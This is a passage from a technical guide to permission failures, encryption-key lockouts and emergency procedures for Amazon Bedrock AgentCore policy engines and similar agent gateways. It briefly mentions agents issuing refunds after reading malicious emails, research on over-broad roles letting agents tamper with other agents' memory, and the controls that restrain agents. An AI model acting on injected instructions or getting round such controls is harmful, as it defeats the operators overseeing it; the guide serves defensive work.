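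Two further permissions control which policies an administrator may write. `ManageResourceScopedPolicy` covers policies for specific gateways, and `ManageAdminPolicy` covers those that apply to gateways in general. AWS's sample grants both. A team could withhold `ManageAdminPolicy` from most administrators so that they can't open every gateway with one broad permit. A team that does this should tell those administrators, who may otherwise mistake the restriction for a fault.

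An administrator also needs `iam:PassRole` to assign an execution role to a gateway. AWS's sample policy allows this only for roles whose names contain "BedrockAgentCore". Later in the same guide, AWS creates an execution role called `MyGatewayExecutionRole`, which doesn't match. An administrator who uses both examples unchanged can't assign the new role to a gateway.

The sample management role also conflicts with AWS's reference on actions and resources. The sample allows `CreatePolicy` on resources that match `policy-engine/*/policy/*`, which covers individual policies inside an engine. According to the May 2026 version of the reference, the action requires permission on the engine itself, whose identifier doesn't match that pattern. The sample also limits `CreateGateway` to gateway identifiers, but the reference lists no resource type for that action, which would mean the role must allow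 it on all resources. If the reference is right, the sample role can't create policies or gateways. The quickest check is to create a spare gateway and a harmless policy with the new role before anyone depends on the role.

Engines encrypted with a customer's own key need further permissions, and mistakes there can cause a more serious lockout.

### Permissions for particular rules and tools

An execution role that works for existing rules may lack a permission that a new kind of rule needs. Temporal policies, which depend on earlier events in a session, need `bedrock-agentcore:GetWorkloadAccessToken` on the execution role. The gateway uses this permission to get a token that links an agent's actions across the session. Without it, tool calls fail with an AccessDenied error when the gateway tries to get the token.

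If the shop adds a temporal limit on refunds, order lookups could fail too, because the gateway needs a token for calls in that session. Once the engine contains a temporal policy, a call without a session identifier also fails, but with a validation error. To fix that, the agent's program has to send the identifier.

AWS's permissions guide links the requirement to gateways where callers sign in with AWS identities. AWS's *Temporal policies* applies it to the gateway's role in general, even if the gateway uses IAM to reach its tools. The cautious choice is to grant the permission whether or not callers sign in with AWS identities.

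Some gateways may already have this permission by accident. During AgentCore's preview period, AWS's *Setting up Outbound Auth* included it for tools that use an API key or OAuth token kept in AWS's secret store. A gateway with such a tool might run its first temporal policy successfully, while one that only runs Lambda functions would fail. A successful test on the first gateway therefore doesn't show that temporal policies will work on the second.

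Guardrail conditions need another permission. AWS added these conditions to AgentCore on 17 June 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). They let a policy use AWS's content filters, which check for content such as violent language, prompt injection and personal data. The filter returns a score between 0 and 1, and the policy compares it with a threshold. For example, Jinno wrote a forbid rule that blocks a prompt if its violence score is above 0.2.

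Jinno explains that AgentCore calls the filter with the execution role's credentials, so the role needs `bedrock:InvokeGuardrailChecks`. Even a role that allows every AgentCore action lacks this permission, because its prefix is `bedrock:`, not `bedrock-agentcore:`. AWS's *Set up permissions* states that the operation has no specific resource to name, so the role has to grant it on `*`. Removing every wildcard from the role would therefore break the guardrail conditions.

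Jinno didn't report what happens when this permission is missing, but the gateway may well block calls, as it did in a related failure. When Jinno wrote one guardrail policy for two targets, the gateway refused every request to one of them, including harmless ones. It returned an error message that it couldn't evaluate the policy, ending with "Please retry". Retrying would not have helped, because the policy's wording was the cause, and splitting the policy in two fixed the problem. If a missing permission has the same effect, an error in a guardrail forbid blocks the call, unlike an error in an ordinary Cedar forbid.

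Finally, the execution role needs permissions that depend on the type of each tool. For a Lambda function, it needs the permission described earlier to run functions. AWS's preview-era instructions add `GetResourceApiKey` for a tool that uses an API key and `GetResourceOauth2Token` for one that uses OAuth. If the credentials are in AWS's secret store, the role must also be able to read them.

Those instructions may now be too narrow, because they grant `GetResourceApiKey` only on the provider that holds the key. By May 2026, AWS's reference also required permission on the token vault and on the gateway's workload identity and its directory, so a role copied from the older page could fail.

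The team can easily tell a missing tool permission from a policy problem by checking the engine's decision. If the shop's traces show "allow" for a $450 refund but the refund function never ran, the fault lies between the gateway and the function, not in the policies.

### Matching the symptom to the role

The table assumes that the policies themselves are correct.

| Symptom | Responsible role | Repair |
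| --- | --- | --- |
| Attaching an engine gives `InternalServerException`, and every call fails | Execution role | Add `AuthorizeAction`, `PartiallyAuthorizeActions` and `GetPolicyEngine` |
| The gateway can't find an engine that exists | Execution role | Make `AuthorizeAction` and `PartiallyAuthorizeActions` cover both the engine and the gateway |
| A log-only trial looks healthy, but calls fail under enforcement | Execution role | Add `GetPolicyEngine` |
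| A new policy ends as CREATE_FAILED with "Insufficient permissions to call gateway" | Management role | Add `InvokeGateway` for that gateway |
| An administrator can't assign an execution role to a gateway | Management role | Allow `iam:PassRole` for the execution role's actual name |
| Calls fail with AccessDenied on `GetWorkloadAccessToken` | Execution role | Add that permission for the gateway's workload identity and its directory |
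| The gateway can't evaluate a guardrail condition | Execution role | Add `bedrock:InvokeGuardrailChecks` on `*`, then check the policy's wording |
| The engine allows a call, but the tool doesn't run | Execution role, or the tool's own policy | Add the permission for that type of tool |

### Fixes that are incomplete or too broad

The troubleshooting checklist in AWS's permissions guide has an item headed "Verify All Four Permissions", but the item lists only `AuthorizeAction`, `PartiallyAuthorizeActions` and `GetPolicyEngine`. This may be a miscount, since the rest of the guide refers to three. But the role that Jinno used also included `CheckAuthorizePermissions`, which appears in neither the guide nor the May 2026 reference. Jinno didn't describe a test without it, so it isn't clear whether a gateway needs it. A team can start with the three documented permissions and, if calls still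 fail, check the traces for the operation that IAM refused.

The guide's fix for `InternalServerException` and its worked example of creating an execution role both apply the policy permissions to every engine and gateway in the account and region. Elsewhere in the guide, AWS tells readers to name specific engines and gateways in production. A team fixing an outage will probably copy the wildcard version, and because the calls then succeed, nothing prompts the team to narrow the permissions.

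This wildcard does limited harm. The role could consult other engines and read their configuration, but it couldn't change any policies. The tutorial's advice to "check IAM permissions for `bedrock-agentcore:*`" after an `AccessDeniedException` is riskier, because someone could take it as an instruction to grant every AgentCore action. The execution role could then retrieve stored API keys and edit or delete the policies meant to restrain the agent, though the role still couldn't run a Lambda function.

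Narrowing the role takes some work. The engine identifier in AWS's example, `my_policy_engine-a1b2c3d4e5`, ends in what looks like a generated suffix, so an administrator can't add it to the role until the engine exists. The gateway needs an execution role at creation, before it has an identifier to put in that role. The practical order is to create the gateway and engine, add their identifiers to the role, and then attach the engine. If somebody later replaces the engine, the role will probably need the new identifier. A deployment script can fill in the identifiers automatically each time.

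### Permission gaps on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's documentation describes similar faults with a comparable gateway, Agent Gateway. The gateway intercepts an agent's outgoing requests and, by default, uses Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP) to authorise them. According to *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity*, the agent's identity must have the permission `iap.resources.egressViaIAP` for each destination.

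The default denial also applies to Google's own services. An agent may need to contact the logging service, the secret store or the agent platform during startup. If nobody has allowed those connections, IAP blocks them and the agent fails with "403 Forbidden" before it handles any requests, even if the team has permitted all its business tools. Google recommends temporarily switching IAP to dry-run mode, its equivalent of log-only mode, or searching the gateway's logs for the blocked addresses.

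The registered address must exactly match the one the agent calls. Google gives the example of a team that registers `aiplatform.googleapis.com` while the agent calls `us-central1-aiplatform.googleapis.com`. The gateway treats the regional address as unregistered and denies the request, unless a separate policy covers unregistered addresses. The address the agent calls can depend on the version of Google's software library, so an upgrade could lock the agent out even if no one changes the policies.

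Some Google Cloud error messages are as unhelpful as those on AWS, where a missing permission can look like a broken service. If the agent's identity can't look up its own project, the log may contain only "google.api_core.exceptions.Unknown: None". The usual fix is to grant the identity the basic role `roles/browser`. If the IAP service is switched off for the project, requests may fail with a message that the gateway "correctly rejected" an unregistered destination, which makes the failure look like normal policy enforcement.

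Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* covers MCP servers on Cloud Run, Google's service for running web applications. It tells administrators who protect such a server with IAP to grant the Invoker role to IAP's own service identity. This is the closest parallel to AWS's execution role. IAP, the enforcing service, needs the Invoker role on the server it protects, in addition to any permission the agent has.

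In Google's older policy format, adding a permission can also remove access, because a grant on one resource replaces the registry-wide grant for that resource. Suppose every agent in a company can use a payments server through a registry-wide grant. If an administrator then gives one new agent its own grant on that server, the other agents lose access. Adding a permit in Cedar can't remove access.

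Developers can also grant a role to the wrong identity. For one missing-role error, Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Identity authentication issues* recommends granting the role to the developer's personal account if the agent runs on their own machine, but to the agent's own identity if it is deployed. An agent can therefore work throughout development using its developer's permissions, then fail when it is first deployed.

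## Lockouts that are hard to reverse

A missing permit or an incomplete execution role stops the agents, but an administrator can still sign in and fix it. Some lockouts also prevent administrators from making the fix. Microsoft calls it a "user lockout" when people can't reach their applications and an "administrator lockout" when administrators can't manage the service.

AgentCore's design partly protects against administrator lockout. A bad Cedar policy can stop every refund in the shop, but it can't stop an administrator from deleting that policy, because IAM governs changes to policies. However, if a team edits its policies through an agent whose tools sit behind the same gateway, a bad policy would block that agent too, so the team also needs a way to change policies that doesn't pass through the gateway.

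Encryption can remove this protection, because administrators may need the same key as the policy engine.

### When the engine loses its encryption key

AgentCore encrypts the policies in every policy engine, by default with a key that AWS owns and manages. A customer can instead supply a key from AWS Key Management Service (KMS), for example to meet a compliance rule or to control who can read the policies. AWS's *Encrypt your AgentCore policy engine with a customer-managed KMS key* warns that if AgentCore can't use that key, it denies every authorisation request. Administrators then can't read, change, delete or create policies.

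In the shop, every lookup and refund would fail, and so would any attempt to add a permit. An administrator may see an error that begins "Access denied for the specified KMS key", which points to the cause.

AgentCore uses the key through two grants, which are KMS permissions for particular operations. It creates both when an administrator creates the engine, and both work only for that engine:

- The policy management grant lets AgentCore encrypt and decrypt policies when an administrator creates, reads, changes or deletes them.
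- The policy evaluation grant lets AgentCore decrypt policies when it decides on a tool call.

AWS warns that revoking only one grant "may result in inconsistent behavior". Presumably, revoking the evaluation grant would make every call fail but still let administrators edit policies. If the management grant were revoked instead, agents would presumably keep running under policies that nobody could change, and the team might not find out until it urgently needed to change one. AWS describes no way to recreate a grant for an existing engine, so it is unwise to revoke an unfamiliar grant just to tidy up.

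Administrators also need their own access to the key. If one administrator can't read the policies but the agents work normally, that person's key permissions are the likely cause.

Losing a key may also have delayed effects. Many AWS services use the KMS key only to unlock a second key, called a data key, which encrypts the data. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes an encrypted disk that keeps working after its KMS key becomes unusable and fails only when someone detaches it and tries to reattach it. AgentCore uses data keys too, so its agents might keep working for a while after someone disables the KMS key. A team that checks five minutes later could wrongly conclude that nothing depended on the key.

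### Which losses an administrator can undo

| What happened | Can an administrator undo it? | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone disabled the key | Yes | Enable it again |
| Someone edited the key policy and cut off AgentCore | Yes, if anyone can still edit the key policy | Restore the missing permissions |
| Someone scheduled the key for deletion | Yes, until the waiting period ends | Cancel the deletion and check that the key is enabled |
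| Someone revoked the grants | Unclear | Ask AWS Support, or build a new engine |
| KMS deleted the key | No | Build a new engine from saved policies |

According to AWS, KMS deletes a key only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), and the key is unusable throughout. The outage should therefore begin while the team can still cancel the deletion. Once the key is deleted, a backup of the key material doesn't help. AgentCore accepts only symmetric keys, and KMS ties data encrypted with a symmetric key to that particular key, so a new key made from the same material can't decrypt it.

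An edit to a KMS key policy is harder to repair if it leaves nobody able to edit the policy again. An AWS account automatically has some access to other resources it owns, but a KMS key policy has to grant that access explicitly. AWS's *Default key policy* gives the example of a key policy that names only one user. If someone deletes that user, only AWS Support can restore access. The default key policy avoids this by giving control to the account, including its root user, the one identity that nobody can delete without closing the account.

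The "complete" sample key policy in AWS's encryption guide could cause a lockout because it lets one role use the key through AgentCore but lets nobody administer the key. An administrator should add these statements to the default policy, not replace it. KMS runs a safety check that should catch such a mistake, but AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* describes an option to bypass the check.

AgentCore doesn't let anyone change or remove a policy engine's customer-managed key, or add one to an engine created without it. AWS doesn't explain why, but changing the key wouldn't rescue a locked engine anyway, because someone would first have to decrypt the policies with the old key. AgentCore's evaluation service does allow key changes, but AWS notes that they fail if the old key is unavailable.

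The remaining option is to create a new engine, load saved copies of the policies, give the execution role access to the engine and then attach it to the gateway. The old engine will probably stay in the account, because AWS's *DeletePolicyEngine* requires an engine to have no policies, and nobody can delete these policies without the key.

### What to arrange before a key fails

AWS tells administrators to add four "summary" permissions to the management role in advance: `ListPolicyEngineSummaries`, `GetPolicyEngineSummary`, `ListPolicySummaries` and `GetPolicySummary`. The ordinary list and get operations can fail without the encryption key, but the summary operations still work because they don't decrypt anything.

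A policy summary contains the policy's name, identifier, status and dates, according to AWS's *ListPolicySummaries*. An engine summary also identifies the encryption key, according to AWS's *GetPolicyEngineSummary*, so an administrator can see which key to repair. If the key cannot be recovered, the administrator can use the list of policy names to check that the replacement engine has every policy.

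IAM doesn't depend on the engine's key, so someone who controls IAM could add these permissions during an outage. But that person may be asleep or on holiday, and the administrator on duty may not know that the summary operations exist.

Summaries can't replace a backup because they omit the text of the policies. The shop might learn that it had a policy called `refund_limit`, but not whether the limit was $500 or $5,000. AWS recommends keeping policies in version control, and the team should keep the key policy there too.

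A team can also make the key harder to lose. In April, AWS (2026) added a key policy condition based on how recently the key was used. Classmethod's *Now you can easily check the last use of AWS KMS keys* describes using it to block anyone from disabling a key, or scheduling its deletion, within 90 days of its last use. An attempt to disable the key failed, as intended. The rule doesn't cover edits to the key policy, so someone could still cut AgentCore off that way.

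### The emergency forbid

Sometimes a team wants to stop everything. AWS gives this policy for an emergency shutdown:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action,
  resource
);
```

A forbid rule that matches every request overrides every permit, so the engine denies all tool calls. This is the right choice when agents are doing harm and the team doesn't yet know which caller or tool is responsible. For example, several of a shop's agents might start issuing refunds after reading malicious emails. If the team knows that the refund tool is at fault, it can forbid only that tool and leave order lookups working. If someone has stolen a user's account, forbidding that username is enough.

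It covers every gateway that uses the engine, so a team that wants to stop only one should name it in the policy.

The emergency forbid may fail if nobody has prepared for it. The default validation mode would probably reject it with a `DENY_ALL` finding, so the administrator would have to choose `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`. The management role also needs the `InvokeGateway` and `ManageAdminPolicy` permissions. After creating the forbid, the administrator must check that it is `ACTIVE` and that a test call fails.

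It is easier to create the policy in advance, leave it in log-only mode and enforce it when needed. Microsoft similarly recommends keeping backup sign-in policies in report-only mode, with "ENABLE IN EMERGENCY" in their names so that people can find them under pressure.

An administrator can lift the forbid in three ways:

- Delete the forbid, which requires `DeletePolicy`. This is the simplest way.
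- Narrow it or return it to log-only mode, which requires `UpdatePolicy` and the permissions needed to create it.
- Detach the engine or put the whole engine in log-only mode, which requires `UpdateGateway`. This removes every other limit too, including the shop's $500 cap on refunds.

If the engine has temporal policies, a policy change may also end sessions in progress, so some agents may have to start again.

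Disabling the encryption key would also stop every call, but it is a poor choice in an emergency because administrators couldn't read the policies or delete a faulty one until they restored the key.

### Two older administrator lockouts

Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, keeps files in "buckets", and each bucket can have its own access policy. A policy that denies everyone also blocks the administrators who would correct it. AWS's *How do I regain access to my Amazon S3 bucket* first suggests meeting the policy's conditions, for example by connecting from an allowed network address. If the policy has no conditions, someone must sign in as the root user or use the organisation's central management account, because ordinary administrator access isn't enough. AWS Support can't recover the bucket.

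For years, the main remedy for a faulty bucket policy was a root login that someone had to keep ready for each account. In November 2024, AWS introduced short-lived root sessions, which let a central team delete the policy without a permanent root password in every account (AWS, 2024).

Microsoft Entra ID, which manages sign-ins for organisations, can lock out administrators in a similar way. Its Conditional Access policies can require a second proof of identity or an approved device before someone signs in. If such a policy covers every administrator and the required method stops working, no administrator can sign in to change the policy. Microsoft also describes a lockout that can occur when every administrator needs approval to activate their role and only active administrators can give it. If none is active, no one can approve a request.

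Microsoft recommends keeping at least two emergency accounts outside these controls in case of a lockout. These accounts belong to no individual, use a different sign-in method from the normal administrator accounts, and are exempt from Conditional Access policies that could block them.

Neither case involves agents, but the same fault can occur wherever the repair depends on what has failed. AgentCore avoids the S3 version, though a shared encryption key, or an approval system that runs through the blocked gateway, can still cause a similar lockout.

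### Failing closed or failing open

When the gateway can't get a decision from the engine, it can either refuse the call (fail closed), as AgentCore does, or let it through (fail open).

The best argument for failing closed is that if the engine failed open, anyone who could break it could bypass its policies. An attacker who wanted an unlimited refund could flood the engine with requests or remove one of its permissions. Accidentally leaving a permission out of the execution role would also silently disable every policy.

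Refusing a call can also do harm, which is the best argument for failing open. Suppose an agent monitors the shop's servers and has a tool that alerts the engineer on duty. If a cloud outage takes down both the shop and the policy engine, failing closed blocks the alert just when the engineer needs it. Teams may also react to an outage by detaching the engine, which is worse than a small, planned exception.

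Tools that move money, delete data or send messages outside the company should generally fail closed, because the harm may be permanent and a person can usually issue an urgent refund by hand. Failing open suits tools where blocking a valid call would do more harm than allowing a wrong one, such as an alert that can go only to a fixed list of engineers. Order lookups are less clear because they change nothing but can expose customers' addresses. They should probably fail closed too, with the shop's staff looking up urgent orders themselves.

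A service can also keep using old information. Amazon Verified Permissions, AWS's Cedar service for ordinary applications, may do something like this if it loses its encryption key. AWS's *Encrypting Resources in Amazon Verified Permissions* warns that decisions may then be "stale or inaccurate", whereas AgentCore denies requests in that situation. Stale decisions keep legitimate work going, but they could also fail to apply an emergency forbid added a minute earlier.

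Microsoft advises organisations to make these choices before an outage. It suggests sorting applications by how long the business can do without them (minutes, hours or days), then deciding whether each should get full or restricted access. For agents, the team should also consider how much damage one wrong call could do. An AgentCore team that wants one tool to fail open has to give it a separate route, such as a gateway without a policy engine, and put strict limits in the tool itself. Switching the shared engine to log-only mode would open the refund tool as well.

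### A break-glass procedure

Break-glass access is emergency access that people use when the normal route fails. AWS recommends arranging it in case an engine becomes inaccessible. The following procedure adapts the AWS and Microsoft guidance to agents.

1. **Create an emergency management role.** It needs permission to delete and update policies, update gateways and read the summaries. Whoever uses it must also be able to enable the encryption key, cancel its deletion and edit its key policy.
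2. **Give at least two people a way to reach the role.** Their sign-in shouldn't depend on the usual identity provider, the agent gateway or one person's phone. Microsoft suggests physical security keys in separate fireproof safes.
3. **Set an alert for every use.** It should go to people other than the person using the role.
4. **Find the cause before changing anything.** If every call fails, check the encryption key, the execution role and any recent forbid. Save the logs and record the current settings.
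5. **Make the smallest repair that works.** If someone disabled the key, enable it. If a forbid is the cause, delete that forbid and leave the permits alone.
6. **Test a call that should succeed and one that should fail.** In the shop, a $450 refund on returned goods should go through and a $500 refund should not.
7. **Undo the temporary changes.** Compare the live policies with the copies in version control, remove anything extra and replace the emergency credentials.
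8. **Review what happened.** Someone should check whether the emergency was real and whether each action was appropriate.
9. **Practise at least every 90 days.** Microsoft recommends the same interval for testing emergency accounts, and also testing them when administrators leave or change jobs.

The emergency role should be for people only. If a team responds to a lockout with a permit that lets its agents call every tool, the agents will work again and nobody will have much reason to remove the permit. A Cedar permit like the shop's has no expiry date. If an agent must work during the repair, the temporary permit should name one caller, one tool and one gateway, and the team should schedule its deletion when they create it.

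Microsoft and AWS differ on how long emergency access should last. Microsoft keeps its emergency accounts permanently active, because an activation step could fail in the same outage that makes the accounts necessary. Permanently active accounts are attractive to attackers, so the alerts matter. AWS's root sessions for locked buckets expire quickly, but they only work if the central account is available. A team using AgentCore can combine the two approaches by keeping the sign-in route permanently open and each session short.

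## How engineers traced their first failures

Finding the cause of a lockout can take much longer than repairing it. In December 2025, an engineer at Classmethod restored a gateway with one short IAM policy, but spent a long time working out what the policy should contain, and published each step. chaosreload's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战*, a hands-on lab in Chinese that its author last checked in March 2026, describes several other faults.

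### An internal error on an existing gateway

The Classmethod engineer had two gateways. The engineer had set up one by following AWS's instructions for the new policy feature, and it worked. The engineer had built the other, older gateway in the AWS console to reach a web API. After attaching a policy engine to the older gateway from the console's policy screen, the engineer requested the gateway's list of tools. The request failed with "InternalServerException - Policy evaluation failed for list tools".

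The engineer first suspected a badly written policy. But an ordinary policy denial gives a different type of error. To rule the policies out, the engineer deleted all of them from both engines and requested the lists again. The working gateway returned an empty list, which is correct for an engine with no permits. The older gateway returned the same internal error. With no policies left on either side, the policies couldn't explain the difference. (On a production gateway this test would cut off every tool, so it belongs on a trial one.)

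The engineer then turned on logging, but the log entry only repeated the error message. A trace, which splits a request into steps, was more useful. It showed that `PartiallyAuthorizeActions`, the step in which the gateway works out which tools a caller may see, had ended with status 403, the usual code for a lack of permission. The trace also gave the error type as "user", which suggests a fault in the customer's setup. The gateway's reply had status 200, the code for success, so a monitoring system that checked only the reply's status code would have missed the failure.

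The 403 pointed to IAM, so the engineer compared the two gateways' execution roles. The working gateway's role allowed every AgentCore action, while the older gateway's role allowed only `GetGateway`. Because the gateways also differed in other ways, the engineer tested the role by giving the older gateway the more permissive one, and the error disappeared.

The engineer returned to the original role and found a new IAM policy, which the console had apparently generated. It granted the three permissions a gateway needs to use a policy engine, limited to that engine and to gateways with a matching name. With this policy in place, the original role worked too.

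The fault occurred because the engineer had attached the engine from the console's policy screen, which left the gateway's role unchanged. Attaching an engine while creating a gateway, or changing the role on the gateway's own screen, added the permissions. The engineer checked this by creating a new gateway with an engine attached from the start, and it listed its tools successfully.

Changing the role alone removed the error, which is good evidence that the role was at fault. The evidence for each individual permission is weaker, because the engineer added all three together and every test listed tools without calling one. The trace shows that the gateway needed `PartiallyAuthorizeActions`, but the case for the other two relies on AWS's permissions guide, which now describes this symptom and its repair. The same engineer, Jinno, still had to work around the fault in July 2026, after the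 preview had ended.

### The working role allowed too much

Copying the working gateway's role could end the lockout for anyone who repeats this diagnosis. However, besides its AgentCore permissions, that role could read every secret in AWS's secret store and run every Lambda function. The Classmethod engineer used it only as a test and then replaced it, but someone in a hurry might leave it in place once the error disappeared.

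The shop's gateway needs to run three functions, but the copied role also lets it run one that deletes old orders and one that pays salaries. The agent can't use these extra permissions directly, because the gateway holds the role and the Cedar policies still apply to each call. But if someone later registered the wrong function as a tool, IAM would not stop the gateway from running it.

Working from the trace is safer than copying a powerful role. The trace shows which operation IAM denied, so an administrator can add that one permission and try again. If another operation then fails, the next trace should show it. This takes a few more minutes, but there are no excess permissions to remove afterwards.

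Other AWS samples grant similarly broad permissions. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* describes research by Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks. The team found that the roles generated by AgentCore's starter toolkit let any agent read and tamper with the memory of every other agent in the account.

Engineers' case reports probably under-represent over-broad permits, because people write up the faults that stop their work, and an over-broad permit doesn't stop any. A collection of such reports would therefore contain many lockouts and few over-broad permits, even if over-broad permits were more common. The reports can show that each mistake happens and what it looks like, but not how often it happens.

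### A refund of 500 that failed

chaosreload tested AgentCore about three weeks after its general release, using a refund tool much like the shop's. The permit allowed amounts under $1,000. AgentCore drafted it from an English sentence in about 17 seconds, with this condition:

```
context.input.amount.lessThan(decimal("1000.0"))
```

The results depended on how the test program wrote the amount.

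| Amount sent | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 500.0 | Allowed |
| 500 | Evaluation error |
| "500", as text | Evaluation error |
| 999.99 | Allowed |
| 1000.0 | Denied |
| 2000.0 | Denied |
| −100.0 | Allowed |

Agents send arguments in JSON, a text format with only one kind of number, so most programs treat 500 and 500.0 as equal. But Cedar has separate types for whole numbers and decimals. The lab's tool declared its amount as a `number`, which AgentCore's schema converts to a decimal. According to chaosreload, the gateway still reads an amount with no decimal point as a whole number, which the policy can't compare with a decimal.

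In the shop, this fault would look random, because a refund of $449.99 would go through and one of $450 would fail. It might also appear only after launch, since Python writes 450.0 with its decimal point and JavaScript writes it as 450. A team could test its policies with a Python script, see every test pass, and then deploy a JavaScript agent that fails on every whole-dollar amount.

The same mismatch could do more harm in a forbid. Cedar skips a policy that raises an error, so a forbid on refunds of $500 or more might not apply to a request that gives the amount as 500, without a decimal point. chaosreload added such a forbid, which correctly blocked 500.0 and 750.0. The lab doesn't report the result for 500, so a team that relies on a forbid like this should test that case.

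AWS's current documentation neither confirms nor rules out the fault. Neither the schema page nor *Limitations*, which limits decimals to four places, explains what happens to a whole number. The sample policies on the patterns page cover whole numbers, text and lists, but not decimals. The tutorial avoids the problem by declaring the refund amount as an `integer`, so its test with 500 should pass.

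A team can test its own gateway for the fault by sending 500 and then 500.0. A more lasting fix is to declare the amount as an `integer` number of cents, which makes the shop's limit 50000. The refund function must then expect cents too, and the team must rewrite any policy that uses decimals.

### A refund of −100 that passed

The lab also confirms on the live service that a permit with only an upper limit allows negative amounts. The refund function behind the gateway didn't reject them either, because its code approves any amount.

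chaosreload's results list "allow" as the expected outcome for −100 and mark the test as a success. By the wording of the rule, that is correct. But a test whose expected result comes from the rule can only show that the engine applies the rule. To find out whether the rule itself is right, the expected results have to come from someone who knows the business, such as the manager of the shop's refunds desk. That person would presumably object to a refund of minus $100.

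### Faults in how callers sign in

chaosreload got the error "Policy Evaluation Internal Failure" on a gateway that didn't check its callers' identity. According to the lab, every Cedar request needs a principal of type `OAuthUser`, which requires a signed token.

This explanation is partly wrong, or at least out of date. Jinno ran policies successfully on a gateway that identified callers through IAM, where the principal is an `IamEntity`. The schema has no type for anonymous callers, which fits the lab's result. But in the current AWS tutorial, a refund is supposed to pass its policy on a gateway that doesn't check callers.

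AWS may have changed the gateway's behaviour after March, or the lab's error may have had a different cause. The error message is worded much like the one the Classmethod engineer traced to a missing permission, and chaosreload doesn't describe a trace or list the execution role's permissions. When this message appears, it's therefore worth checking the role as well as the sign-in setting.

chaosreload also found that AgentCore refuses to switch an existing gateway from no caller check to signed tokens. The error is "Authorizer type cannot be updated", and the only remedy was to delete the gateway and build another. This could catch a team that follows the tutorial and later takes its advice to secure the gateway for production. The replacement gateway has a new identifier, so permits that name the old one no longer match. An execution role limited to the old gateway needs editing too. It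 is easier to choose the sign-in method before writing any policies.

Another error in the lab, "insufficient_scope", occurred because the token lacked a required scope, which is a label for something the token's holder may do. The lab's gateway required a scope called `PolicyTest/invoke`, but tokens from a username-and-password sign-in through Amazon Cognito, AWS's identity service, didn't include it. chaosreload fixed this by using the client credentials method, in which a program signs in with its own identifier and secret.

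That repair could cause a new problem in the shop. A client credentials token identifies a program, not an employee, so it may not contain a role. In that case, the gateway would accept the caller, but the refund permit wouldn't match because it requires the role "customer-service". The shop needs a sign-in method that identifies the employee and supplies the scope.

### A permit that the validator rejected

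When chaosreload tried to create a permit without a `when` condition, AgentCore's validator rejected it as "Overly Permissive". The rule is probably narrower than the lab's wording, which suggests that every permit needs a condition. AWS's tutorial gives `permit(principal, action, resource);` as an example of a policy that AgentCore rejects, and attributes the rejection to the missing gateway. It adds that any policy naming a specific tool must also name a specific gateway.

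A permit that names one tool and one gateway may pass validation without a condition. The documentation for AWS's library for defining cloud resources in code gives an example that lets signed-in users call a weather tool and uses strict validation. The example isn't conclusive, because its tool name has two underscores where AgentCore uses three.

The same documentation includes a permit for every action on a gateway, labelled for development, with the validator's findings ignored. In July, Jinno used a permit that covered every gateway using the engine. This did no harm in a short trial but would be too broad for production.

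### Misleading explanations from the agent

An agent's explanation of a refusal can mislead the engineers investigating it. Classmethod tested Cedar policies in Strands Agents, which passes the reason for a refusal back to the model. In one test, the policy let the agent send two emails and blocked the third. The agent reported an "access permission error" for the third recipient, but it had permission to send email and had reached a limit on the number of calls. A user who believed the agent's explanation might ask an administrator for access they already had.

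Strands also handles some faults differently from AgentCore. If a Cedar policy raises an error while the agent is running, Strands refuses the call, whereas Cedar normally skips the faulty policy and decides from the rest. An engineer who moves between the two may therefore see different symptoms from the same mistake.

A correct fix can also appear to fail. Strands doesn't apply changes to a policy file until the program calls `reload()`, and if the new file is invalid, it keeps the old policy. An engineer who fixes the file and still sees refusals should check that the new version has loaded before changing the file again.

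### Telling the faults apart

The trace is the best place to start, so a team should turn on tracing before it attaches a policy engine. The Classmethod engineer had to turn tracing on partway through the investigation.

Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, shows an ordinary denial in a trace. The authorisation step has status 200, the decision "DENY" and a reason. The 200 means that the engine reached a decision on the request. The 403 in the earlier diagnosis meant that IAM had stopped the gateway from getting a decision.

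The status of the gateway's reply to the agent is less helpful. The missing permission produced a reply with status 200 in the Classmethod case, while a correctly working forbid produced a 403 in Jinno's tests on a different type of target. The following steps therefore rely on the trace and on the text of the error:

1. **Find the policy step in the trace.** It is called `AgentCore.Policy.AuthorizeAction` for a tool call and `AgentCore.Policy.PartiallyAuthorizeActions` for a list of tools. If there is no such step and the error mentions the token or its scope, the fault is probably in authentication. Fix the sign-in before looking at the policies.
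2. **Check the status of that step.** A 403 with no decision indicates a missing permission. Add the permission for the refused operation to the gateway's execution role.
3. **Read the decision and its reason.** Status 200 with "DENY" is a policy denial. If the reason names a policy, a forbid matched. If it says there were "no determining policies", no permit matched.
4. **Send the same value in another form.** If a permit should have matched, or the message mentions an evaluation error, try 500 and then 500.0. If only one works, the fault is a type error. chaosreload doesn't show the trace of a type error, so this test is more reliable than looking for one there.
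5. **If the decision is "ALLOW", look beyond the permits.** The tool may have refused the gateway, or a rule may have blocked the tool's answer.

A blocked answer needs particular care because the action has already finished. AgentCore's `suppressOutput` rules check an action's result and can withhold it, for example because it contains an email address. In Jinno's tests, the error began "Output blocked by policy". If the shop applied such a rule to its refund tool, the customer would already have the money when the agent received the error, and an agent that tried again could pay the refund twice.

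## Over-broad permissions in incidents, measurements and surveys

Engineers' case reports can't show how common over-broad permissions are, but researchers have estimated it by comparing what agents and their tools are allowed to do with what the work requires. The estimates range from about a tenth to four-fifths of the software examined, mainly because the studies measured different things.

### Granted, needed and used

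An agent's granted permissions are everything the system lets it do, and its needed permissions are the ones it can't finish its task without. Teams often infer what an agent needs from the permissions it has used, which appear in the logs. This method is imperfect because an agent may issue no refunds in March but have to issue one in April, or it may use a tool the task didn't require.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores for the gap between the permissions an agent is granted and those it needs. Over-privilege leakage is the share of unneeded calls that a defence would allow, with harmful calls weighted more heavily. Sufficiency is the share of needed calls that it would allow. A defence that denies every call has zero leakage but also zero sufficiency, so neither score is enough on its own.

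Suppose the shop's gateway has seven tools. A complaint about a broken coffee machine needs three of them (order lookup, refund and email). The other four do different amounts of harm, and Ajar's scale would weight them roughly like this:

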